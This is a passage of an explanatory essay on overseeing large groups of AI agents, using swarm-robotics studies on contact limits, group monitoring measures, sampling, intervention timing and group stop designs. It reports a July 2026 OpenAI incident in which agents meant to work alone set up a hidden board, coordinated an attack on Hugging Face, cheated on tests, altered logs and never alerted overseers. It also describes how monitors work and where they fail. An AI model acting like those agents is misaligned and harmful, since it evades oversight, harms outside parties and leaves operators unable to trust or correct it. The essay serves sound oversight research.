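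Experiments with sparsely and densely connected groups of agents suggest that some contact is very useful, but more is often not worth adding. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of team structures, agents connected by an orchestrator did better than agents working separately, but letting them also talk to each other brought no further gain. The teams were small, so the result may not hold for a hundred agents.

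Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, tested 13 language models under limits like those of a robot swarm. Agents moved around a grid and worked together on five tasks, such as carrying food to a nest. Each agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it and could send short, anonymous messages to agents nearby. Some clusters of agents worked together but failed to share what they knew with the rest of the group. Some agents also seemed to forget where the nest was, possibly because their memory held only the last five views. Letting each agent keep private notes for longer would address this.

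Widening each agent's view from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 squares generally improved performance on four of the tasks. A 7 × 7 view added little, and slightly worsened performance when agents had to push an obstacle together. This is only indirect evidence about limiting contacts, because the view determines how much an agent sees, not how many others it can write to. Sixteen agents were better than eight at pushing the obstacle, but larger groups were worse at collecting food, probably because the agents got in each other's way.

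Ruan and colleagues found that, in several tasks, the messages an agent had received predicted its next action better than what it could see did. But the content of messages was only weakly related to whether the group succeeded, which depended more on how the agents moved together. Limiting messages might therefore have done these groups little harm. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, without training them for the tasks, and newer models may make better use of messages.

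Sparse contact also delays agreement, as Passaro and colleagues found with three of their four models. The delay could help if it gives the agents time to find better evidence, but it only wastes time if they just need to pick a date format. Conventions that don't matter to anyone outside the group are therefore better written into the agents' instructions than left for the agents to settle through sparse contact.

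The most serious drawback of a cap is that it also holds back corrections. If one agent discovers that a notice is out of date, and others accept its correction with probability 0.2, the correction will also reach only about 5 agents. Talamali and colleagues' robots avoided this problem because supporters of the better site broadcast more often, and every robot that changed its mind measured the new site for itself. Language-model agents have neither advantage unless someone builds it in. An overseer could let corrections go to everyone at once through a channel that only a person or a checking program can write to.

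### Why the limits belong in the infrastructure

A robot can't transmit beyond its radio range. Language-model agents have no such physical limit, and they can communicate through any shared resource they can write to, such as a calendar, a log, a file name or, as in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, a software repository.

One shared channel can undo all the other limits on contact. If 100 agents have four contacts each and the acceptance rate is 0.2, the spreading number is 0.8. If they also all read and write one shared file, each has 99 contacts and the spreading number rises to almost 20. Robots can lose their natural limits in the same way. Talamali and colleagues' robots heard from the whole swarm only because a central computer counted the supporters of each site and sent the totals to everyone.

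An instruction such as "do not contact agents outside your team" is a weak limit because it depends on every agent following it every time. The systems the agents run on have to enforce the limit. A central message service can block messages to anyone not on the sender's list and count messages against the quota. File permissions can stop one team from writing where another team reads. Each agent's login should give access only to what its task requires, and a new tool should start with no access to anything shared.

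Some shared resources have to stay open because the agents are working on them. For example, a hundred programming agents may all need to read the same code. But each can edit its own copy, and a test program or a reviewer can check the changes before they enter the shared version. Each agent's changes still have 99 potential readers, so the check has to reduce the chance that an error gets through. It would have to stop about 95% of errors to bring the spreading number from almost 20 to below 1.

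## Monitoring the population as well as each agent

Limits on contact can fail, so an overseer has to keep measuring what the whole population does as well as checking each agent. When Nembrini and Winfield's radio-linked swarm split, a monitor that compared each robot with its rule would have detected no fault.

### A few numbers for a whole swarm

Swarm researchers summarise the state of a group in a few numbers. One is alignment, also called polarization, which shows how far the robots are heading the same way. Give each of $N$ robots an arrow $u_i$ of length 1 that points in its direction of travel. The alignment is the length of the average arrow:

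$$P = \frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\right|$$

If each robot's heading is drawn as an arrow of length 1, the length of the average arrow is 1 when all the robots have the same heading and close to 0 when the arrows cancel out. A hundred robots with random headings give about 0.09 on average, so a value that low is not evidence of coordination.

Spread is the robots' average distance from the centre of the group. Cluster size is the share of robots in the largest set whose members can all reach one another by radio, directly or through other robots.

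An overseer needs several of these numbers because each one can be the same for swarms that are behaving differently. A swarm that has split into two halves travelling the same way still has an alignment of 1, but its largest cluster has fallen from 100% of the robots to 50%. If the halves travel in opposite directions, the alignment is 0, as it is for robots circling a common centre. Researchers recognise the circling group by its rotation, which reaches 1 when all the robots circle the centre in the same direction.

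Summaries can also be enough for a human operator. In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2012), people guided a swarm on a foraging task with three levels of radio bandwidth. Operators did poorly at the lowest level but well at the other two. At the medium level, the system compressed the robots' reports into information about the swarm as a whole.

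### What a few robots reveal

Calculating a swarm's alignment requires a report from every robot, which may be impractical. In *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, Brown and Goodrich (2014) asked whether an observer could tell what the whole group was doing from only a few robots. They simulated 100 robots that move at a constant speed, turn away from very close neighbours, line up with those a little further off and turn towards distant ones. With the same settings, the robots may form a flock, which travels in one direction, or a ring, which circles a nearly stationary centre. Brown and Goodrich chose settings that made the two about equally likely, so that knowing the settings would not help predict the outcome.

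They then looked for measurements that a robot could make without knowing its own position, and chose its turning rate and number of neighbours. Robots in a flock mostly travel straight and are packed closely together, while robots in a ring keep turning around an empty space. In simulations with 200 robots, a robot had an average of 47 neighbours in a flock and 19 in a ring.

Their program combines the reports of the sampled robots with Bayes' rule:

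$$P(b \mid \text{reports}) \;\propto\; P(b)\prod_i P(d_i \mid b)\,P(\omega_i \mid b)$$

Here $b$ is a possible group behaviour, $d_i$ is the number of neighbours that sampled robot $i$ has, and $\omega_i$ is its turning rate. Suppose one robot out of 200 reports 30 neighbours. If the counts follow bell curves with the averages and variation that Brown and Goodrich measured, this report is about 3.8 times as likely from a flock as from a ring, and the chance that the swarm is a flock is 79%. If a second robot also reports 30, the ratio rises to about 14 and the chance rises to 93%.

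Brown and Goodrich tested the program on 100 runs with random starting positions, of which 53 ended as rings and 47 as flocks. After 90 seconds, when the patterns had formed, the program was highly accurate even with one sampled robot. After five seconds it did extremely badly. Many future rings began as long, thin flocks before they turned into rings. The real flocks also began stretched out, so their robots had few neighbours and looked like members of a ring. A sample is least informative while a pattern is still forming, which is when an overseer would most like to recognise it. Berger, Seversky and Brown (2016), in *Classifying Swarm Behavior via Compressive Subspace Learning*, later worked on predicting the pattern before the swarm settles.

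A second model, based on animal groups, was harder to classify. Its rings have no large gap in the middle, so neighbour counts are less informative. The program needed more than ten robots and several reports from each, and it mostly erred by mistaking flocks for rings. The method works well when each robot's situation clearly reflects the state of the group.

### Robots that check one another

When nobody can watch a swarm from outside, the robots can monitor their neighbours. In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) had each robot flash its lights at regular intervals and adjust its timing to the robots around it, as some fireflies do, until they all flashed together. A robot that has broken down completely stops flashing, and its neighbours treat the missing flash as a sign of failure. They drive over and grip the failed robot to simulate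 a repair, and it starts working again after 15 seconds. In tests on real robots and in simulation, a group with this simulated repair could survive fairly high failure rates.

The flash works like a heartbeat signal and shows little more than that the robot is switched on. In a thesis on fault detection in swarms, Millard objects that a robot with dead motors would go on flashing in time with the rest. That kind of robot held up Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm far longer than a completely dead one did. A status page that shows which language-model agents are running has the same weakness, since an agent that keeps passing on a false claim will still appear healthy.

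Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, tried to detect half-working robots by their behaviour. Each robot watches the robots within a metre of it and answers six yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it is moving, whether it has a neighbour within 15 cm, and whether it changes direction when others are near. Neighbours exchange their answers and keep the majority's answer to each question. Every robot then runs a program, modelled on the immune system, that tolerates behaviour common among the robots it can observe and marks rare behaviour as abnormal. After nine seconds, the robots vote on each neighbour, and a verdict needs more than five votes.

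They tested this in a simulation of 20 robots, one of them faulty. When all the robots had the same task, such as flocking or gathering, the swarm recognised the faulty robot 89% of the time on average for five types of fault. It recognised the other two types only 55% and 32% of the time. Some of these misses were harmless, because the robots weren't using the broken sensor. In others, healthy neighbours moved out of the faulty robot's way, which hid the fault.

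When no robot was faulty, the swarm correctly treated its members as normal between 97% and 99% of the time. Even this low error rate can produce many false alarms when most robots are healthy. If each of the 19 healthy robots is wrongly under suspicion 2% of the time, there are on average 0.38 false alarms at any moment, compared with 0.89 true ones, so about 30% of the alarms are false. With the same error rates and one faulty robot among 1,000, there would be about 20 false alarms for every true one. Tarapore and colleagues could reduce false alarms by having the robots observe for longer before they voted, but the swarm then took longer to recognise a real fault.

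This method's great advantage is that nobody has to define normal behaviour in advance. When the whole swarm switched from one task to another, false alarms stayed at 1% or less. But Millard points out that if most of a robot's neighbours are faulty, their behaviour becomes the standard, and the program may mark healthy robots as abnormal. To stop the standard from depending on the majority, he proposes giving each robot a copy of its neighbours' control program, so that it can simulate what they should do next and compare this with what they do.

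Nobody can do quite the same for language-model agents, because a copy of the model may give a different answer each time. But an overseer has a written assignment for each agent, and it stays the same whatever the other agents do. Comparing an agent with others on similar work is a good way to find one stuck in a loop. To find out whether most of them have drifted from their work, the overseer has to compare what they are doing with their assignments.

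Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a particular situation, other copies are likely to follow. He recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

### Group measures for language-model agents

Agents have no heading or position, but the systems they run on can record who wrote something, who read it and when. An overseer can calculate four useful group measures, mostly from these records.

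The simplest measure of the population is the number of links between agents. Agent A has a link to agent B if B has read something A wrote, whether in a message, a file or a code repository. Comparing the links with each agent's list of permitted partners shows whether agents are following the interaction rules.

The largest connected cluster is the biggest set of agents that links join together, directly or through other agents. It can grow very suddenly. In a large population with links placed at random, the share $G$ of agents in the largest cluster satisfies

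$$G = 1 - e^{-cG}$$

where $c$ is the average number of links per agent. If $c$ is below 1, the only solution is $G = 0$, which means that every cluster is a tiny part of the population. At 1.1 links per agent, the largest cluster contains about 18% of the agents, at 1.5 it contains 58%, and at 2 it contains 80%. A few extra links can therefore join most of a fragmented population together while the average number of links hardly changes. Real links are not random, so the overseer should calculate the cluster from the records rather than from the formula.

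The share of agents engaged in the same activity is harder to measure. A program can count how many agents are using the same tool or contacting the same outside website, but to sort messages by subject, the overseer probably needs another language model, which will make mistakes. The share is still worth measuring because agents can converge without contacting each other. Anderson notes that something in a shared environment, such as a passage in a code repository, could lead many agents astray together while the links between them looked normal.

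The remaining measure is the concentration of task-giving. In a population where agents assign work to each other, let $s_i$ be agent $i$'s share of all assignments. The effective number of task-givers is then

$$n = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Ten managers who each give 10% of the assignments count as 10. If one of them gives 55% and the other nine give 5% each, the count falls to about 3.1. A fall like this means the group increasingly depends on one agent, whose mistakes will reach many others.

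The overseer needs a normal range to interpret these measures, and can get one from a trial run. A software team should have one large cluster, with most of its agents on the same project. Agents that are supposed to work alone should have no links, so their largest cluster should be a single agent.

### What a sample can and cannot find

The overseer will also want to read what some of the agents are writing. Reading everything is expensive, so the usual answer is to check a random sample. If a share $q$ of the population belongs to some group, a check of $n$ agents finds at least one member with probability

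$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Checking 60 agents gives a 0.95 probability of finding at least one member of a group that makes up 5% of the population. If the group makes up only 0.1%, the probability falls to 0.06, and the overseer would have to check about 3,000 agents to raise it to 0.95. Checking 60 new agents every hour would give an even chance of finding a member after about 12 hours, provided the group didn't grow.

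These figures hold only if the reader recognises every member they come across. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding a 5% group falls from 0.95 to 0.78.

Brown and Goodrich needed to sample only one robot because every robot in a flock is part of the flock. An unwanted activity among language-model agents may begin with two or three of them, while the rest show no trace of it. A sample can therefore reveal an activity that is already widespread, but it will probably miss one that is just beginning.

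Counting links has no such limit, because a program can count them for every agent. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should have no links, so nobody needs statistics to interpret even one. But the count shows only that two agents are in contact, and somebody still has to read their messages to find out why.

### Which measure would have moved first

These measures can be compared on a real population using the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and each was meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July from OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

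They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up themselves. The board started on the evening of 8 July, and over 50 agents joined within a few hours. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent joined and became the main coordinator. On 11 July the agents turned to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 of them took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined the attack.

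| Measure | Value if the agents had worked alone | Value during the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 0 | Over 1,000 within hours of the first |
| Largest connected cluster | 1 agent | Over 50 agents within hours, about 1,200 over the whole period |
| Largest share of task-giving | No assignments between agents | One agent gave about 20% on 9 July and about 5% on 11 July |
| Share of agents on one activity | Low, since the agents had many different tasks | Over 90% of the 533 agents on 11 July |

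The links would have changed first, followed within hours by the largest cluster. Either change would have given OpenAI more than two days' warning of the attack. The warning could have come earlier, because some agents had used a smaller board about five hours before the main one. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has also described agents using unauthorised boards during training since May. A count that covered only the main board would have missed the activity on these other boards.

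An alarm based on the main coordinator's share of assignments would have been misleading. The coordinator gave about 10% of all assignments while it was active, but its share fell as the attack grew, because it became less active and other coordinators took over. An overseer who watched only this number might have thought the problem was fading. The share also understates the coordinator's influence, because agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. The sample is small, so the true proportion of agents could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but it is probably well above 10%.

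The share of agents doing the same activity would have given the clearest signal, but also the last one. By then, a program that compared each agent with its neighbours would have flagged the few agents that stayed out of the attack. None of the 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, and only a handful considered it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

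A random sample would have found the board late. If an overseer had checked 60 of 20,000 agents at random when 50 were on the board, the check would have had about a 14% chance of including at least one of them. With all 1,200 on the board, the chance would have been about 98%.

This comparison has the benefit of hindsight. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident doesn't show how well that monitoring would have worked. Counting the links might also have been harder than it sounds, because the agents communicated through a shared store of software packages, where ordinary downloads also leave traces that other agents can see. A program would have had to separate these traces from deliberate messages.

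The volume of activity might have been a cruder sign, but one that was easier to detect. The part of the store that held the board had about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and only 1.2 million of them belonged to messages and files on the board. From an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues thought that under 5% of the rest, or fewer than a million entries, came from ordinary use. Most of the others seemed to come from agents looking for ways to cheat on their tests.

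The figure of over 90% covers only agents that were already on the board. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. It is therefore unclear how much the agents influenced one another and how much they shared an inclination to cheat. Group measures can't separate the two, but the tests for herding can.

The records were also not completely reliable, since many were missing a small part and agents had altered some. An overseer should therefore measure the group using logs that the agents don't have permission to change.

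### What monitoring costs

During six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of model credits, which the company provided for free. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the cost was roughly $300 per transcript. They could read only a small part themselves and left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

Despite the cost, the findings remained uncertain. While preparing an early chart, one of the analysing agents missed a large amount of data, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The analysing agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made that agent's conduct sound more innocent. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the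 analysing agents, so the investigators were relying on the kind of monitor that Anderson advises against. They found no case of the model lying to them, but could not rule it out.

To check whether their collection of transcripts was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 was enough because they were checking whether the transcripts accounted for most of the messages, not looking for a rare one.

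Continuous monitoring uses fewer resources per agent, but it has to run all the time. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). The system covers all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools, and all use of the newer model Astra. It checks the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and other programs check the model's internal state. Anything suspicious goes to an automated investigator, which can page staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

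The 20% applies only to the computing power being monitored. If a company monitored 30% of its use, the extra computing power needed would be about 6% of the total, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share it monitors. The Next Web also cites earlier OpenAI research that found that monitoring a model's reasoning doesn't prevent all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intentions. As The Next Web describes it, the system works mainly on individual models, so group measures would have to be added.

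Those measures should add little to the cost of oversight, at least where the logs already exist. An ordinary program can count links and find the largest cluster using only the writer, reader and time of each message. The overseer can run it on every agent, then read the transcripts of only the agents it flags and a random sample of the others. Suppose it flags 50 of 20,000 agents and the overseer also reads the transcripts of 60 others picked at random. At $300 each, the 110 transcripts would cost $33,000, while reading all 20,000 would cost $6 million. The real figures would probably be lower, because Wijk and colleagues analysed many of their transcripts more than once. The random sample is worth paying for because it may reveal a widespread mistake that agents are making without contacting one another.

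## Deciding when a person should step in

Monitoring can show that a group has changed, but a person still has to decide whether to step in. A swarm can do better if its operator waits for it to settle before giving a new command, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. A robot working alone usually does worse the longer its operator ignores it.

### Why a later command can finish sooner

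Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, gave the idea a formal definition. One of them, Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, describes it for an operator with one command to give, which sends the swarm towards a set of goal states. Let $J(t)$ be the moment the swarm reaches the goal if the operator gives the command at time $t$. The swarm's state at time $t$ is neglect benevolent if waiting would bring that moment forward:

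$$J(t') < J(t) \quad \text{for some } t' > t$$

A system shows neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

Suppose a tightly packed swarm has just received a command to form a circle with a radius of 10 metres. Each robot's speed per second is a tenth of the distance it still has to go, so it slows down as it gets close. After $t$ seconds the radius is $r(t) = 10(1-e^{-t/10})$. The operator now wants a 5-metre circle instead. If the second command comes at time $t$, the robots are within 10 cm of their new places at

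$$J(t) = t + 10\,\ln\frac{|5-r(t)|}{0.1}$$

unless they are already that close when the command arrives.

| Second command given | Radius at that moment | New circle finished |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 m | 39 s |
| After 3 s | 2.6 m | 35 s |
| After 7 s | 5.0 m | 7 s |
| After 20 s | 8.6 m | 56 s |

Waiting helps because robots heading for the 10-metre circle pass the 5-metre mark at speed, while robots heading for the 5-metre circle approach it slowly. Timing matters, since the swarm finishes at 22 seconds if the command comes after 6 seconds and at 24 if it comes after 8. If the operator wants a 15-metre circle instead, waiting delays the swarm, which finishes after 50 seconds if the command comes at once and after 53 if the operator waits for 7.

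An early command can also break up the group. In one of Sycara's examples, a swarm split when the operator redirected it immediately, and only four robots reached the new goal. When the operator waited, the whole swarm did. Thome (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, demonstrated the principle with real wheeled robots that formed a square and then a line.

Sycara also reports a proof that every stable linear system with unchanging rules shows neglect benevolence. A stable system settles at its goal after a disturbance. The proof shows only that such a system has some states in which waiting helps. Waiting doesn't always help, as the 15-metre circle shows.

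### What a delay does to an operator

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea with 21 participants, who each guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots sensed it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. The operator could stop the robots, give them a heading, or make them stay 1.5 to 3 metres apart.

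Each robot misread the heading by a random amount, then corrected itself every two seconds by averaging its heading with its neighbours'. A new heading brought the errors back, so the robots had to start averaging again.

Each participant did the task three times, in random order. One version had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the display was 10 seconds out of date, so operators saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. The third had the same delays, but the display also predicted where each robot would be by the time a new command could take effect.

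| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

In an experiment by Walker and colleagues, a delay made operators wait, and the swarms they left alone longer were better connected. Connectivity is zero when a swarm has split and rises as more links hold it together. Walker and colleagues take this result as considerable support for neglect benevolence, the idea that a swarm can benefit from being left alone for a while. But operators found the most targets when they had no delay and gave the most commands. The delay also gave them old information, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of waiting from the harm of acting on it. It gives stronger support to the claim that frequent commands disrupt a swarm than to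 the claim that waiting gets more done.

The predictive display removed most of the loss. The remaining difference from the version without delay was not statistically significant, but 21 people are too few to rule out a small difference.

People can also get better at choosing when to step in. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had participants redirect a swarm from one formation to another. The participants learned to approximate the best timing, and did better when the display showed the quantities on which the robots were converging. People can learn timing this way only if the group behaves the same way each time.

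### When the operator is wrong

Good timing doesn't help if the operator's command is a mistake. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated a swarm that chooses among sites the way honeybees choose a nest. On its own, a swarm of 50 robots picked the best of 6 sites in 65% of runs and the best of 48 in 39%, so a well-informed operator could have helped. The operator could place a beacon that attracted robots already exploring nearby. A stronger beacon also sent out robots waiting at the base and made them ignore sites outside its area.

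The simulated operator kept pushing for one site whatever the robots found. With the strong beacon, the swarm could end up at any site the operator chose, however bad. With the weak beacon, the swarm still chose the best site more often. When the best site lay behind traps that the operator didn't know about, the swarm lost at least 80% of its robots with the strong beacon and at most 21% with the weak one.

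An overseer of language-model agents faces the same trade-off. A message that every agent must obey spreads a correction quickly, but it spreads the overseer's mistakes just as quickly. The overseer should therefore check the facts behind a correction before sending it, and slow the agents down in the meantime if the problem is growing.

### How many robots one person can direct

Sycara gives an estimate for robots that work independently. While one robot runs unattended, the operator can help others. If a robot can go without attention for $N$ minutes and then needs $I$ minutes of it, one person can handle at most

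$$1 + \frac{N}{I}$$

robots. With 20 minutes alone and 5 minutes of attention, that is five. The limit is much higher if one command can direct a whole group.

The best field evidence comes from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied its final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. On the main data-collection days, one commander directed 81 to 93 physical drones and ground vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and couldn't see the robots directly.

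The commander picked a tactic, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and a central program chose suitable robots nearby. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compares the commander to a quarterback who chooses a play and makes small adjustments. The system was not a pure swarm by the definition used here, because the program assigned the work.

Adams and colleagues measured workload with sensors that recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, a program turned these readings into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Only 3.2% of 12,181 scores reached that level, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The commanders completed their missions, and Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots.

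The workload figure is probably less certain than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model of a different task for visual workload, which can't show when a commander had too much to look at. The program had also learned from people supervising a simulated aircraft, and the noise meter kept failing. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and other people swapped batteries, watched for safety and relayed messages. The exercise shows that a trained expert with a support team can direct about 100 robots.

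Ignoring most of the robots was safe partly because of their default behavior. Drones flew home when they finished a tactic, and ground vehicles waited where they were. The mission was also planned in phases, and the commander decided when to start the next one. Both ideas suit language-model agents. An agent that finishes its task, or gets no answer within a set time, can save its work and stop. Agents can also wait for a person's approval between phases, such as before moving from comparing suppliers to placing orders.

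### From a hundred robots to thousands of agents

OpenAI's July 2026 test involved tens of thousands of agents. If one person looked at each of 20,000 agents once in an eight-hour shift, they would have 1.4 seconds for each. Adding more people helps only a little. Anthropic reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, its programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Only about one stretch in a thousand exceeds these lengths. Even if every agent could work alone for 45 minutes and each review took 5, one person could handle 10 agents, and 20,000 agents would need 2,000 people. The true number would be higher, because an agent can keep working for longer than it can safely go unchecked.

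Human attention is already scarce. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

People therefore have to respond to alerts about groups of agents, as the DARPA commander directed groups of robots. If 20 alerts arrive each hour and each takes 10 minutes to investigate, the work fills 3.3 people's time. The overseer needs more than four people because a queue builds up whenever several alerts arrive at once.

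The order in which people handle alerts also matters. Sycara describes experiments in which operators searched for victims while repairing faults in their robots. When repairs took different amounts of time, putting the shortest job first was never significantly worse than the best alternative on any measure. A first-come, first-served queue resolved faults more slowly. For interacting agents, though, the shortest job may be the wrong one to start with, because some problems spread while they wait. It makes more sense to start with the problem that will become unmanageable soonest.

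### When waiting is dangerous

An operator can safely leave the robots in the circle example alone, because a short calculation shows where they will end up. In general, neglect benevolence depends on the group settling into an acceptable state. Engineers can prove that this will happen under some swarm rules, but nobody has a comparable proof for groups of language-model agents at work.

Some Llama groups in the naming game never settled on a word, and a group that does settle may make a bad choice and stick with it.

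Waiting can also make a problem much bigger. If each mistaken agent passes an error on to an average of 1.6 others, the error reaches about 26 agents in five steps and about 290 in ten.

The advice to wait may be wrong for conventions. A few agents with the right instructions could probably sway a group that hasn't yet agreed, but a settled convention can be hard to overturn. An overseer who cares which convention the group adopts should step in before it settles on one.

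One part of neglect benevolence does carry over. An overseer should give each correction time to work before sending another. If a different correction follows too soon, some agents will be following the first and others the second, much as each new heading brought back the errors in Walker and colleagues' swarm. The overseer should wait at least the longest time an agent may take to read new instructions, plus the monitoring delay. In extreme cases, an agent that reads instructions only between stretches of work could miss a correction for over 45 minutes.

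### A rule for waiting, slowing, correcting and stopping

Whether the overseer can afford to wait depends on how fast the problem is growing. Suppose it has reached $n$ agents, the number doubles every $d$ minutes, and the overseer can accept at most $L$. If it takes $a$ minutes to find the cause and $b$ minutes for a correction to take effect, the time to spare is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{L}{n} - a - b$$

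Suppose 10 agents are using an out-of-date price list and the limit is 100 agents. Finding the cause takes 40 minutes and correcting it takes another 20. If the number of affected agents doubles every 30 minutes, it reaches 100 after 100 minutes, which leaves the overseer 40 minutes to spare. If it doubles every 10 minutes, it reaches 100 after 33 minutes, well before the 60 needed for a correction. In that case, cutting every agent's message quota to a quarter would stretch the doubling time to 40 minutes and leave 73 minutes to spare, provided the error spreads only through messages and slows in proportion. The overseer should check that the growth has slowed, because a message quota has no effect on an error in a shared file.

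| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| The same change ended acceptably in trials with this model, network and task, the number affected is not growing, and the agents can't do anything irreversible | Wait, and set a time for the next check |
| The cause is unknown, and the problem is growing or there is no time to spare | Slow the group and hold irreversible actions, such as payments, for approval |
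| The overseer knows the cause and has confirmed the right information | Correct all the affected agents at once, then wait for the correction to take effect |
| Agents are acting outside their permissions, serious harm could come before a slower measure works, or the problem keeps growing after one | Stop the affected agents, or the whole group if nobody can tell which are affected |

The overseer should wait only if all three conditions for waiting are met, but any one of the conditions for stopping is enough to stop. If several rows apply, the overseer should take the strongest action.

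A correction should go through a channel that the agents recognise as the overseer's. In one comparison Sycara presents, robots adopted a command in 20 steps when they passed it on as coming from a leader, but took 4,000 when the leader could influence them only as an ordinary neighbour. AI agents may likewise treat a correction as one more opinion if it seems to come from an ordinary colleague.

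People are sometimes asleep or busy with another alert, so the group should slow down automatically if nobody responds within the time to spare. Slowing is the best of the four actions to automate because it doesn't require knowing the cause and a person can easily reverse it. If the alarm is false, the group loses some time but its work is intact.

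## Stopping the whole group

A group stop is the most drastic action an overseer can take. Ending one program or switching off one robot is usually easy, but stopping thousands is harder because some will be out of contact when the order goes out, some will be halfway through a task, and some may have started other agents that the overseer doesn't know about.

### Three ways to deliver the order

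A broadcast goes from one transmitter to every member at once. An infrared transmitter above the arena can pause all the Kilobots in a swarm this way. A broadcast is fast, but it misses any member that can't receive it. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of missing a message, about 100 of them keep running after one broadcast. Three broadcasts would almost certainly reach everyone if the misses were unrelated, but an agent that has lost its connection misses all three. The overseer therefore needs every member to confirm that it has stopped, and has to assume that any member that doesn't reply is still running.

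A relay passes the command from neighbour to neighbour, so it can reach members that the overseer can't contact directly, but it takes longer than direct contact. In the naming-game experiments, the arena was 45 cm wide and messages travelled 10 cm, so a command that entered at one corner would need at least seven hops to reach the opposite one. With 2.5 seconds between broadcasts, that would take roughly 10 to 20 seconds. With only five robots in the arena, the relay would often stall until two of them came within range of each other.

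Robots that relay a stop command must keep transmitting after they stop moving, or the command won't spread past the first robots that receive it. The overseer must also be the only one who can create the command. If any of 1,000 members can issue it, and each does so by mistake once in 10,000 hours, the group will halt needlessly about every 10 hours. The solution is a digital signature, a code that only the overseer's secret key can produce but any member can check. Members can then pass on a stop command without being able to create one.

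Relays are a poor fit for language-model agents because a relay depends on the same agents that the overseer wants to stop. None of the roughly 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident alerted OpenAI, so such agents probably can't be relied on to pass on a stop order.

A lapsing permission lets each member act only for a short period, which the overseer keeps extending. To stop the group, the overseer stops granting extensions. Members that have lost contact stop too, because they don't need to receive a message.

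The engineer has to decide how long each permission lasts. Suppose a renewal goes out every 10 seconds and 1% of renewals get lost. If permission lasts 30 seconds, an agent stops by mistake when three renewals in a row are lost, which has about a one-in-a-million chance of happening. But 10,000 agents need about 86 million renewals a day, so about 86 agents would stop by mistake every day. If permission lasts 50 seconds, it takes five lost renewals in a row, and only about three agents a year would stop by mistake, but a real stop could take up to 50 seconds. As with broadcasts, the calculation assumes that losses are unrelated. A breakdown in the service that sends the renewals would halt every agent.

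| Design | Does it stop a member that has lost contact? | Time to take effect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | No | Almost none | Some members never receive the order |
| Relay | Only if a neighbour can reach it | Grows with the number of hops | The group has split, or members don't pass the order on |
| Lapsing permission | Yes | Up to the length of one permission | A fault in the renewal service halts everyone |

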